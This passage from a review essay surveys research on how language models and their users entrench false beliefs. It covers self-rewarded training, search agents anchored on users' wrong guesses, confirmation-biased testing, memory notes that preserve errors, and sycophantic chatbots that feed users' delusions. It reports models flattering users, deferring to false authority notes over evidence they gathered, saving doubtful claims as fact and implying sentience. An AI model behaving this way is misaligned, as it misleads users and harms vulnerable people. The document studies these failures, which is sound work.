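| RESTRAIN | 51.0% | 35.8% |
| True answers | 51.4% | 39.6% |

On the Qwen model, RESTRAIN's average score nearly matched that of training on true answers. The gap was larger in maths, where RESTRAIN scored lower on all four tests, but it made up ground on the two science tests. On the other model, a clear gap remained.

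Lin and colleagues' method, TTRL-Guard, intervenes during the extinction window. While the majority answer keeps changing, the method reduces the reward for that answer and gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. In the 45% and 40% example, this would keep some support for the right answer. Once a disputed problem has settled, the method skips many of the updates on it. With TTRL-Guard, the Llama model got worse on 28.0% of problems, down from 60.2%, but average accuracy in the three models was only about 2 to 5 percentage points higher than with plain majority voting.

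Zhang and colleagues instead look at how the model reached its answer. They found that the intermediate steps in correct attempts usually point towards the final answer early and consistently, while incorrect attempts waver for longer. Their method, CoVo, rewards steady attempts and adds a bonus for exploring less likely steps. In their tests, it did about as well as training on true answers, but its advantage over plain majority voting was small. CoVo can also reward false conclusions, since a model can reason steadily towards them.

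These methods change how much a model relies on its own answers, but they provide no new evidence about which answers are right. He and colleagues studied a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. A working combination is hard to find but easy to check, so they had the model check each of its answers instead of taking a vote. Its rewards became less accurate around step 200, when it began to exploit its own checking, but they recovered while its true performance kept rising. For problems like this, an ordinary program can also do the checking, and its standard of correctness does not change as the model learns.

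## Search agents that start from a wrong hypothesis

A language model with a search tool can get new evidence, unlike one that only grades its own answers, but a wrong first guess can still affect what it searches for and when it stops searching. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave models a wrong guess before letting them search and recorded what the models did at each step.

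### Finding, opening and using counter-evidence

Xiao and Yu generated 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 short documents about invented people and events, so that the ten models they tested could not answer from memory. They used 200 of these worlds to study wrong guesses by the user. In one, the user asked who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables and added, "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?" The right answer was Dagny Vantiel. Three documents supported each candidate, but the ones for Vantiel were firsthand records from the time and the ones for Corvane came later, so a careful reader had reason to prefer Vantiel.

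Each model could make up to eight tool calls. A call either ran a keyword search, which returned up to three titles with a few words from each document, or opened one document in full. For comparison, each model also answered the same question from the same documents without the user's guess. The program that wrote the documents also labelled them, so Xiao and Yu could check whether a model had found counter-evidence, whether it had opened the document containing it, and whether it still gave the wrong answer afterwards.

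In the last three columns of the table, the first figure is the percentage without the guess and the second is the percentage with it.

| Model | Change in accuracy (points) | Found counter-evidence | Opened it | Gave the wrong answer after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | 76.0 → 20.5 | 75.5 → 20.5 | 19 → 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | 75.5 → 34.5 | 75.5 → 33.0 | 1 → 0 |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | 75.5 → 66.0 | 58.0 → 25.5 | 2 → 6 |
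| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | 75.5 → 75.0 | 74.5 → 67.5 | 23 → 45 |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | 75.5 → 75.3 | 75.5 → 73.7 | 1 → 25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −15.2 | 75.3 → 75.4 | 75.3 → 74.4 | 5 → 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.0 | 75.5 → 75.5 | 73.5 → 75.0 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +2.0 | 79.5 → 80.5 | 76.5 → 78.0 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +2.0 | 77.0 → 79.0 | 76.5 → 77.0 | 0 → 0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, failed almost entirely at the first stage, finding counter-evidence. It lost 42 points of accuracy and found counter-evidence 41 points less often, but in the 66 worlds where it opened counter-evidence, it never gave the user's wrong answer. Qwen3-Next usually found counter-evidence but often left it unopened. Haiku 4.5 found and opened counter-evidence about as often as before but still lost 15 points of accuracy, about 11 from wrong answers and the rest from declining to choose. Its failure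 resembles that of the people high in schizotypy, who chose to see the clearer pictures but revised their beliefs too little. The other three Claude models had no detectable loss. Xiao and Yu excluded the tenth model, Claude Fable 5, because too many of its responses were empty.

The last column is less certain than the others. It compares models on different sets of worlds, and a model that opens counter-evidence in only a few worlds may do so in the easier ones. It also counts any incorrect answer that mentions the wrong candidate's full name.

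### Why a search for a name finds support

Sol's queries help explain why it found so little. The wrong candidate's name appeared in 68% of them when the user's guess was included, up from 15% without it. The search tool matches keywords, so a query that names Corvane mostly returns documents about Corvane. Xiao and Yu therefore can't tell whether Sol preferred evidence that supported the guess or just copied the user's words into its queries, which is a natural way to begin a check.

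Searching for a guessed name is a weak test because it is likely to turn up support even if the guess is wrong. A correct Bayesian would gain little confidence from the result, while a model that didn't account for how it had searched would become too confident. Both would answer "Corvane", so we can't tell from accuracy figures whether Sol was overconfident or stopped with too little evidence.

*Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) describes a similar risk in agents that write research reports. An agent that finds a document supporting its hypothesis early on can go on to run similar queries, get more supporting results, and may stop before it finds any counter-evidence. Every citation in the report could then be accurate even though the conclusion is wrong.

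It is also unclear how much of the effect is deference to the user. A correct guess from the user raised accuracy by 2 to 30.5 points, so models gave weight to the guess whether it was right or wrong. When Xiao and Yu instead asked models to state their own hypothesis before searching, accuracy changed much less, and the only reliable change was an improvement in GLM-5. This matters for the comparison with delusions because people with delusions hold on to their own beliefs. But a model has no basis for a guess about an invented world, so its own hypotheses may have been too vague to mislead it.

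### Instructions to look for the other side

Xiao and Yu tried two extra instructions on six of the models, again with the wrong guess in place. The first was to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis before answering. With it, Sol found counter-evidence 39.5 points more often and its accuracy rose by 40 points, which nearly reversed the loss caused by the wrong guess. The second was to open at least one source for each candidate the model had seen. This raised Sol's accuracy by only 21 points, probably because a model whose searches have turned up only one candidate can follow the instruction without looking further.

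Opening more counter-evidence did not always lead to better answers. When told to look for evidence against its hypothesis, MiniMax M2.5 opened counter-evidence 7 percentage points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. GLM-5 opened counter-evidence hardly more often, but its accuracy rose by 30 points, so the instruction seems to have changed how it used documents it was already reading. MiniMax may be bad at judging between documents that disagree, since even without the user's guess it gave the wrong answer 23% of the time after opening counter-evidence. These tests were exploratory and used only one wording of each instruction.

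### Result order and dead ends

A model can also start from a wrong hypothesis because of what the search tool shows it first. In a separate set of worlds, Xiao and Yu limited models to three tool calls. The first page of results held one document for the right answer, one for the wrong answer and one irrelevant document, and they swapped the order of the first two. Listing the document for the wrong answer first made nine of the ten models give that answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 points. The direction of the effect on Fable 5 is uncertain because some of its responses are missing.

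Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, which had resisted the user's wrong guess, were among the nine. Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in none of the 58 worlds where it opened the right document, but in 43% of the worlds where it didn't, so its main problem was stopping its search too early. MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong answer 66% of the time even after opening the right document.

When Xiao and Yu put the full text of all the evidence in the prompt, its order had no detectable effect on nine models and still affected only Qwen3-Next. However, this comparison also removed the need to use calls to open documents. When models had to open documents themselves, a model that had read one on each side had little reason to prefer either answer, so order may have acted mainly as a tie-breaker. Many models reasonably declined to choose, and GLM-5 did so in 89% of trials.

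A third experiment tested whether earlier searches along a dead end keep a model from changing direction. Answering the question required a chain of four documents, but the model's history already contained ten searches along a different chain that led nowhere. Any long history might distract a model, so Xiao and Yu also gave models a history of the same shape and length that was irrelevant to both chains. They counted a model as changing direction if any of its new searches returned mostly documents from the chain that led to the answer.

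Qwen3-Next changed direction in all the worlds when it had no history, in 87% of them with the irrelevant history and in 23.5% with the dead end. The dead end accounted for 63.5 percentage points of the drop, and the length of the history accounted for the other 13. Seven other models changed direction 3.6 to 17.4 points less often with the dead end than with the irrelevant history, and MiniMax M2.5 was unaffected.

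Psychologists have linked this kind of persistence in people to a sense of responsibility for the earlier choice. The models showed no sign of that, since describing the earlier work as another assistant's rather than their own made no detectable difference. By contrast, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's excess confidence in a visible answer disappeared when they attributed the answer to another model. The dead-end effect may have a simpler explanation. The prompt told models to continue from where they had left off, and some may have taken this as an instruction to stay on the same path.

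### Noticing evidence without acting on it

Agents on larger tasks also fail to use evidence they have found. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studied models that use tools to judge another agent's work. A false note from a supposed authority overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, even though the judge then collected decisive evidence. Some judges checked the work, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Others invented support for the note, or stopped checking at the first sign that it was right.

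*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested agents on biological data after removing or reversing the evidence for the expected answer. When the evidence was missing, the agents noticed but often gave the same answer anyway, and the Claude agents still received 77% of the benchmark's credit. Reversing the evidence often failed to change the answer too. It might be reasonable to distrust data that contradict known biology, but in most of the runs where agents kept the old answer, they never mentioned a conflict. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that agents ignored evidence in 68% of more than 25,000 runs and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%.

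Modern reasoning models seem to have more trouble working out which evidence they need, and recognising that it bears on what they already believe, than doing the arithmetic. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that they calculate posteriors exactly when the problem determines what those should be, and stay consistent over ten or more pieces of data. Poor arithmetic is therefore probably not why search agents keep a wrong hypothesis.

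### The 2-4-6 task

The model in Xiao and Yu's worlds had to find counter-evidence that already existed, whereas people in a classic psychology experiment had to think of a test that could produce it. In 1960, Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. After each triple, he told them whether it fitted.

Someone who suspects the rule is "even numbers going up by two" might try 8-10-12 and then 20-22-24, and hear "yes" both times. But the actual rule was any three increasing numbers, which also allows those triples, so the answers can't distinguish the two rules. Trying 1-5-20 would have shown that the guess was wrong, because it breaks the suspected rule but fits the real one. Wason calculated the ratio of tests that broke a person's current guess to tests that fitted it. The ratio was 1.79 for the six people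 whose first announced rule was correct and 0.24 for the rest.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a similar task. In each of 80 games, the starting triple fitted four possible rules, one of which was the hidden rule. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". On each of its 45 turns, the model stated its current guess, proposed a triple and learned whether that triple fitted the hidden rule.

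They tested eleven model settings, six with written reasoning and five without. All of the models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now far behind the best available. With basic instructions, success rates ranged from 6% for a small Qwen3 model without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In every setting, the model ran more confirming tests than disconfirming ones. The ratio of disconfirming to confirming tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72. At 0.14, about 88% of the tests fit the model's own guess.

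Settings with higher ratios tended to succeed more often, but the ratio does not fully explain success. When the largest Qwen3 model reasoned before answering, its tests became more one-sided, with the ratio falling from 0.50 to 0.14, but the share of rules it found rose from 33% to 41%.

Confirming tests are also not always a mistake, as the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987. Suppose the guess is "increasing numbers" and the real rule is the narrower "increasing even numbers". The triple 1-2-3 fits the guess, so it counts as a confirming test, but it gets a "no", which refutes the guess. The triple 3-2-1 breaks the guess, so it counts as disconfirming, but it gets a "no" under either rule, so the agent learns nothing from it. A low ratio therefore indicates bias only when the real rule is usually broader than the guess. Jhaveri and colleagues say their rules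 are generally broad, although the set includes some fairly narrow ones, such as "all prime numbers".

### Prompts borrowed from psychology

Jhaveri and colleagues adapted two instructions that had helped people with this task. "Think in opposites" tells the model to pick one property of its last triple and propose a new triple with the opposite property. After 8-10-12, for instance, it might try a decreasing triple or one with odd numbers. The "dual goal" prompt asks for two rules, called DAX and MED, where MED covers every triple that DAX excludes. The answers are "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no", so a triple that contradicts the model's guess counts as an example of the other rule rather than a failure.

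In the six settings with reasoning, success rose from 42% to 56%, averaged over the two prompts. Without reasoning, average success was 19% with basic instructions, 25% with "think in opposites" and 13% with the dual goal. The prompts raised the ratio in 18 of 22 comparisons, which makes it more plausible that better tests led to better results. However, only models that could reason about the instruction gained much from it.

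### Notes that carry an error forward

Each of these searches and games started from scratch, so a wrong answer in one could not affect the next. Runaway belief drift needs information to carry over from one task to the next, as it now does in the many agents that write notes for their own later use.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, describe how an agent's own note can keep it from finding out that the note is wrong. Suppose an online service times out several times because it is busy, and the agent writes down that the service has failed. The agent then stops calling the service, so it never learns that the service works again. This is the same bad bootstrap as the bacterium's, except that the error is stored in a written note instead of a low estimate.

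Their remedy, BeliefMem, stores rival conclusions, such as "the service has failed" and "the service was busy", each with its own probability p. When new evidence supports a conclusion,

new p = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − strength of the evidence)

up to a maximum of 0.99. A conclusion at 0.7 would rise to 0.85 after evidence of strength 0.5, and to about 0.93 after the same again. Evidence for a rival lowers it to 0.25. In a simulated household, agents with this memory completed 60% of tasks, compared with 29% when the memory kept only the likeliest conclusion. Liao and colleagues also planted 102 false memories and followed each with ten observations, some accurate and some misleading. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many of the false memories as a memory that stored single conclusions.

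The researchers supplied the observations in that test, so it did not measure whether an agent that had given up on a service would choose to call it again. The formula also treats every piece of evidence as independent, so an agent that recorded the same timeout several times would become more certain each time, as in circular inference.

Some of the false notes an agent saves come from a user. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, ran 1,600 tasks on each of 16 models in two agent systems. In each task, a user made a doubtful claim in one chat, for example that throwing things away is never the right way to deal with clutter. The agent then answered questions in a new chat, where it could see its own notes but not the earlier conversation. Its answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where it had saved the claim and 35.6% of runs where it had not.

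In 38.8% of runs, the agent saved the claim as more settled than the user had presented it, for example as a background fact, and in 25% the agent left out that the claim came from the user. An agent that later reads such a note lacks the information it would need to discount the claim. *KEEPER* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a false claim survives as an agent repeatedly rewrites its memory.

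Newer models failed less often. In one of the two systems, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. But among the newest models, agents that saved the claim still failed 2.4 times as often as those that didn't. Part of this gap may exist because the agents that saved the claim already believed it. In a test on one model, MiniMax-M3, a strong instruction not to save the claim lowered the failure rate from about 36% to 30%, which suggests that the notes do contribute. Asking the agent to correct the note lowered the rate by about 6 points, compared with less than 3 when the user took the claim back in conversation.

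### Whether the errors compound

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) comes closest to testing whether such errors grow. Suppose a household robot writes the rule that mugs are always in cupboards. It then looks only in cupboards, so it records finding mugs only there, and it writes the same rule again when it next draws lessons from its records. Deleting the first rule would not help, because the records it shaped would remain.

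Wang and colleagues had agents complete ten rounds of 50 tasks, adding to their memory while the underlying model stayed the same. In one comparison, agents wrote guidance from their past records when they needed it, then either kept it for later or discarded it. Discarding it gave better results in all four settings. For Llama-4-Scout in the simulated household, success was 54.7% with discarding and 26.7% with keeping. The gain in the other settings was between 3 and 12 points.

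This shows that kept rules can do harm, but not that they get worse with each generation. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as suspect if agents did worse on tasks where they used it, and found that rules descended from suspect ones were more often suspect themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. Task difficulty could produce the same pattern, since agents may keep using certain rules on the hardest problems, so Wang and colleagues call it an association and do not claim that errors amplify. In a separate test with 30 tasks, an agent succeeded on 23% when given no rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with incorrect ones, so it completed only about one fewer task with incorrect rules than with none.

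Training is the other way one search could affect the next. Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models on triples the models had proposed under the "think in opposites" prompt. The models then did about as well in the number game without the prompt as they had with it, and improved somewhat at a different task, working out which objects switch on a machine. The smaller model also got better at recovering from wrong answers in maths. After up to five retries, it solved 60% of the problems from a 2025 contest, up from 33% before training.

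A model can therefore learn a way of gathering evidence from its own past behaviour. Training on one-sided searches might teach it a worse habit in the same way, but Jhaveri and colleagues trained only once, on tests that a helpful prompt had already improved. None of these studies trained a model on what it had gathered from a wrong guess and then let it search again. The outcome would probably depend on how developers chose the training examples. If they kept only searches that ended in answers they knew to be correct, they would discard most of Sol's one-sided ones. If they used a majority vote or an AI judge instead, they might keep them, since Sol gave the user's wrong answer in many worlds and a judge can defer to the same false claim.

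## Long conversations between people and chatbots

In the search experiments, the user gave a wrong guess once, at the start. In a long conversation, the user responds to every reply, so a chatbot that supports a belief can make the user surer of it, and the user then invites more support in the next message.

Chatbots tend to agree with users and validate what they say, which researchers call sycophancy. One cause is that developers train chatbots on people's ratings, and people often rate replies that agree with them higher. Journalists and support groups have linked sycophancy to cases in which users developed outlandish beliefs. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. The Human Line Project, a non-profit for people harmed in this way, has recorded almost 300 cases.

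### A user who updates correctly and is still misled

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether perfect reasoning would protect a user. In their simulation, the user is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random according to how strongly they believe each side. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time.
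2. The chatbot privately draws two facts that bear on the question.
3. The chatbot sends one message. An impartial reply reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic reply is whichever message would most support the opinion the user has just stated, whether or not it is true.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The sycophancy rate is the probability that a reply is sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50–70% for leading models in 2025. They define a catastrophic spiral as a conversation in which the user becomes at least 99% sure of the false answer within 100 rounds. The chatbot only supports whatever the user said last, so it has no goal of convincing the user of anything.

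A "naive" user assumes that every reply is impartial. In the simulations, each fact points to the true answer 60% of the time and to the false one 40%, so a naive user multiplies or divides their odds by 1.5 after every message. Starting from even odds, they reach 99% confidence in the false answer once they have seen 12 more messages for it than against it.

Spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. With a chatbot that was always sycophantic, they happened in half of the 10,000 simulated conversations, because its replies contained no information about the world and whichever opinion gained an early lead prevailed. Even a 10% sycophancy rate raised the number of spirals significantly.

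Suppose a naive user is 70% sure of the false answer and the chatbot is always sycophantic. The user assumes the replies are impartial, and so should expect a message supporting the false answer 54% of the time. Such a message actually comes 70% of the time, because that is how often the user states the false opinion. The user's belief therefore rises on average from 0.70 to about 0.73, a predictable change that breaks the martingale property. The higher belief makes the user more likely to state the false opinion again, which leads to runaway belief drift.

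The user applies Bayes' rule correctly but with the wrong likelihoods, because they treat a message chosen to please them as a random sample of the facts. The agent that misread its soft tests made the same error, except that it chose those tests itself. Correct updating is therefore not enough when the reasoner misjudges the source. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) similarly concludes that users who receive examples generated from their own hypothesis grow more confident without getting any closer to the truth.

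Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused spirals too, but significantly fewer than a sycophantic chatbot at every rate above zero. False information therefore causes some spirals by itself, and feedback between the user's opinion and the chatbot's replies causes more.

### True facts and suspicious users

In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, restricting the chatbot to true facts led to fewer spirals, but they still became more common as the sycophancy rate rose. The chatbot could still choose which of its two facts to mention. Only 40% of the facts support the false answer, but at least one fact in a pair does so 64% of the time, and the chatbot can then report that one.

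A rough calculation from the same settings shows that this remedy raises the tipping point, the level of false belief above which most of a chatbot's messages will support the falsehood. If half of the replies are sycophantic, the tipping point is 60% for a chatbot that can invent facts and 92% for one that can't. If all of them are, the figures are 50% and 71%. There is no tipping point if fewer than about 17% of replies are sycophantic for a chatbot that can invent facts, or about 42% for one that can't, and a spiral then requires a long run of misleading messages.

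The other remedy is to warn the user. An "informed" user knows how sycophantic replies work but has to estimate how common they are while working out the answer to the question. Spirals were much rarer for these users at every sycophancy rate. At rates between 10% and 50%, they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, spirals became less common because the user could easily detect the flattery and stopped trusting the replies.

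When Chandra and colleagues combined the remedies, spirals still increased with the sycophancy rate. The chatbot restricted to true facts misled informed users more often than the one that could make things up, probably because selective reporting is harder to detect.

However, the effect on informed users must be small, because their picture of the chatbot is correct except for the unknown rate. Averaged over the rates they consider possible, their chance of going from even odds to 99% confidence in a falsehood is at most about 1%. The "ideal Bayesians" of the title include both naive users, who can spiral half the time, and informed users, who seldom do. Chandra and colleagues argue that small risks still matter, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

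Real users may not discount flattery the way the informed user does. Torres came to suspect that his chatbot was sycophantic but kept spiralling. So did Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery.

### What the chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Many of these people came from a support group, and some had appeared in news stories. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly OpenAI's GPT-4o. They defined 28 kinds of message and had another language model label every message.

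Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Common themes were that the chatbot was conscious and that the user had found a revolutionary scientific theory. The chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. More than 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic in some way.

That last figure and the sycophancy rate in the simulation measure different things. Moore and colleagues counted a reply as sycophantic if it summarised the user's views to show understanding, which a good listener might also do. The simulated rate covers only replies selected to support the user's opinion.

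The study has other limits. Moore and colleagues left out logs with no sign of delusions and had no comparison group of ordinary users, so we cannot tell from the logs how common such spirals are, or whether these chatbots were more sycophantic than usual. The researchers had no diagnoses or medical outcomes for the participants. The labelling model matched the human raters' majority label 77.9% of the time. Conversations went on more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest, but people who were already attached to the chatbot may have talked for longer anyway.

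### Influence in both directions

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, searched 390,447 messages, also from 19 users, for signs that chatbots influence users' delusions rather than merely repeat ones that would have developed anyway. Their statistical model uses earlier messages from both the user and the chatbot to predict whether the next one will endorse a delusion. In the model, each delusional message makes further delusion more likely, and this effect fades with every turn. When they removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model, it fitted the logs significantly worse.

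The table shows how quickly each kind of influence faded and how much of it had built up at a typical message. The last column gives the share of messages where the accumulated influence raised the odds of a delusional message more than sevenfold.

| Influence | Half-life in turns | Average accumulated influence (log-odds) | Odds multiplied by more than seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.46 | 0.24 | 3.2% |
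| Chatbot on user | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.8% |
| User on their own later messages | 2.40 | 0.39 | 2.8% |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.52 | 1.09 | 25.8% |

A delusional message from the user had a strong effect on the chatbot, but only 22% of that effect remained after each further turn. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages faded more slowly, with 76% remaining after each turn. After three turns, about 1% of the user's effect would be left, compared with 44% of the chatbot's effect on itself. Slower fading also lets more influence accumulate. If a delusional message came every turn, the total effect would approach 1.3 times that of the latest message for the user's influence and 4.2 times for the chatbot's influence on itself.

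The chatbot in Chandra's simulation has no tendency to stick to its earlier replies, so as soon as the user voices a doubt, it supports the doubt. In the logs, though, the chatbot's past replies seem to have kept the delusion going. This fits Kumaran's finding that models become overconfident in an answer when it is shown to them as their own.

Mehta and colleagues warn that one message can help predict another without causing it. If a conversation turns to a delusional subject and stays there, each delusional message will predict the next even if neither side is influencing the other. The labelling method may also exaggerate persistence, because the program labelled each message using the three before it as context, which could make neighbouring labels agree.

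An experiment that encouraged delusions in people would be unethical, so researchers have simulated the user. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) ran 300 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One copy played a worker whose colleagues had gone to lunch without them, and the other played the chatbot. Paranoia in either copy's messages predicted paranoia in the other's next message. But the researchers had told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, and a model playing a worried person may be easier to sway than a real person.

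### Replaying conversations to newer models

Researchers can test the chatbot's side of the loop directly by giving real conversations to other models. *DelusionEval* (2026) did this with 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions. Models showed substantially more behaviour linked to delusions when they were given more of the earlier conversation. Because the researchers controlled how much each model was given, this is better evidence than the logs alone that the history itself made the models behave worse.

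All the model families showed such behaviour at substantial rates, which did not reliably depend on a model's size, its release date or whether it reasoned before answering. But some newer models have improved. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes Spiral-Bench, a set of 20-turn conversations with simulated users, in which GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o and disagreed with users more.

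Models also differ in how quickly they recognise a problem. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from an imaginary user gradually becoming psychotic. Claude Opus 4.5 began to treat the messages as possible signs of illness on day 5, and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 21. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never did. Two versions of GPT-5.1 recognised the problem but never suggested that the user take a break from the chatbot. Each model had only one conversation, and the script stayed the same whatever the model replied, so the study shows how models respond to escalation but not whether they cause it.

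*Lost in Delusion* (2026) argues that each time a model leaves a delusional premise unchallenged, it adds to a "narrative debt" that makes it harder for the model to intervene later when the user is in danger.

### How far a chatbot's own views move

So far this section has discussed the risk to the user's beliefs. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a conversation also changes the views a model expresses. They asked a model a question, gave it a task that filled its context with text, and then asked the question again.

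The experiments used four tasks. In debates, two models took opposite sides on a moral dilemma or on whether to answer a risky request. In persuasion, one model tried to change the other's mind over ten rounds. In the third task, models read long political texts, and in the fourth, they researched political subjects online. Neither of these involved deliberate persuasion. The table shows how often models gave a different answer afterwards. The persuasion column covers only attempts that relied on relevant facts.

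| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 9.5% |

Geng and colleagues also gave models tasks in which choosing a tool or action implied a view. These choices changed too, though not always at the same rate as the models' stated views. After a debate, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed their actions about equally often (40.6% and 40.0% of the time), but GPT-5 changed its stated view more often than that and Claude Sonnet 4 less often.

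A changed answer is not necessarily a mistake. Someone who hears a good argument about a moral dilemma may be right to change their mind, and most of these questions have no agreed answer. A yes-or-no answer can also flip after a small change of opinion. When GPT-5 rated its agreement from 0 to 100 instead, debates moved its rating by an average of 29 points.

One result suggests that the models were responding to more than arguments. Geng and colleagues blanked out up to 200 of the sentences in the political texts that were most relevant to each question. This did not consistently reduce the shift. With three conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers whether it read the originals or the versions with 200 sentences blanked out. The general tone of a text may lead a model to answer as the text's author would, even on points the text no longer discusses. The test covered only ten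 political questions.

### Drift that levels off

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) challenges the assumption that models drift further as a conversation grows. In one test, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user increasingly pushed for a casual style. In another, models played customers with a fixed goal, such as changing a flight. At each turn, the researchers measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-word probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which served as an example of staying on task.

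The divergence fluctuated around a steady level instead of growing. To estimate that level, Dongre and colleagues fitted the equation

change in divergence = a + b × current divergence

If b is negative, high divergence tends to fall and low divergence tends to rise, and the two tendencies balance at −a/b. For Llama 3.1 70B in the rewriting task, a was 15.5 and b was −1.05, so the balance point was 14.8. When b is near −1, divergence at one turn barely helps predict divergence at the next, so errors were not building up.

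In the customer task, reminding models of their goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence by 6–12%. Reminders had less consistent results in the rewriting task, where the estimated steady level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller Llama model but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger one. The smaller model's fit with reminders had a b of −2.44. Taken literally, this would make each swing away from the steady level 44% larger than the last, so the equation is at best a rough description. The rewriting conversations lasted only eight turns. Divergence can also be steady but high, and the smaller model was consistently much further from the reference than GPT-4.1 was in its own runs.

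### What makes a conversation settle or escalate

These results are compatible with the evidence on spirals, because Dongre's models had a goal that their replies did not change. In a spiral, the chatbot responds to the user's belief and also changes it, so nothing necessarily pulls the conversation back. Escalation is more likely when each side adapts to the other, when the user treats agreement as independent evidence, and when delusional messages arrive faster than their influence fades. The conversation is more likely to settle when outside facts enter it and when the chatbot holds its position.

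*AI Psychosis* (2026) provides some evidence that designers can add such a corrective pull. The escalation weakened substantially when the chatbot's replies were adjusted to how delusional the user's language had become.

The choice of measure also affects whether drift seems to level off. In Geng's persuasion experiments, stated views changed mostly in the early rounds, while actions kept changing through all ten. A yes-or-no answer cannot move further once it has flipped, so the share of changed answers must eventually level off even if the model's confidence is still growing.

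A conversation can also leave the user with a stable delusion. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) models the user's opinion as having two stable states, one objective and one delusional. In Chandra's simulation, many users also ended up almost certain of the truth and others almost certain of the falsehood, so a belief that has stopped changing may be true or false.

### What survives the end of a conversation

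A conversation does not change a model's parameters. Geng and colleagues measured the difference between a model's answers with and without the accumulated text, so the shifts they found should disappear in a new conversation, which starts without that text. The user's belief, however, persists between conversations. The 19 people in Moore's study had about 250 conversations each, with a median length of only 14 messages, and could bring the same conviction to each new one.

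Users can also carry the chatbot's side of a conversation into new ones. One participant asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted versions of that message into many new conversations. Memory features can do something similar automatically, as with the agents that saved a user's doubtful claim in their notes.

Ignoring a user's history would also have drawbacks, because people often change their minds for good reasons. Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift*, tested seven older models on dialogues spread over 10 to 50 sessions. Models that adapted strongly to the user were worse at resisting drift, while those that kept closer to the facts missed legitimate changes in the user's opinions.

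Training can spread a shift beyond the conversation it came from. When a chatbot learns sycophancy from people's ratings, it becomes part of the model and is present at the start of every new conversation, even with users who have never asked for agreement.

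## What the cases share and where the comparison fails

False beliefs can persist in a patient, a simulated bacterium and a language model in ways that look alike. The table compares the main cases. "Deployed kind" means the kind of language model that companies release, even if researchers tested a small version.

| Case | What feeds the belief back to itself | What weakens outside correction | Outcome | Agent |
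|---|---|---|---|---|
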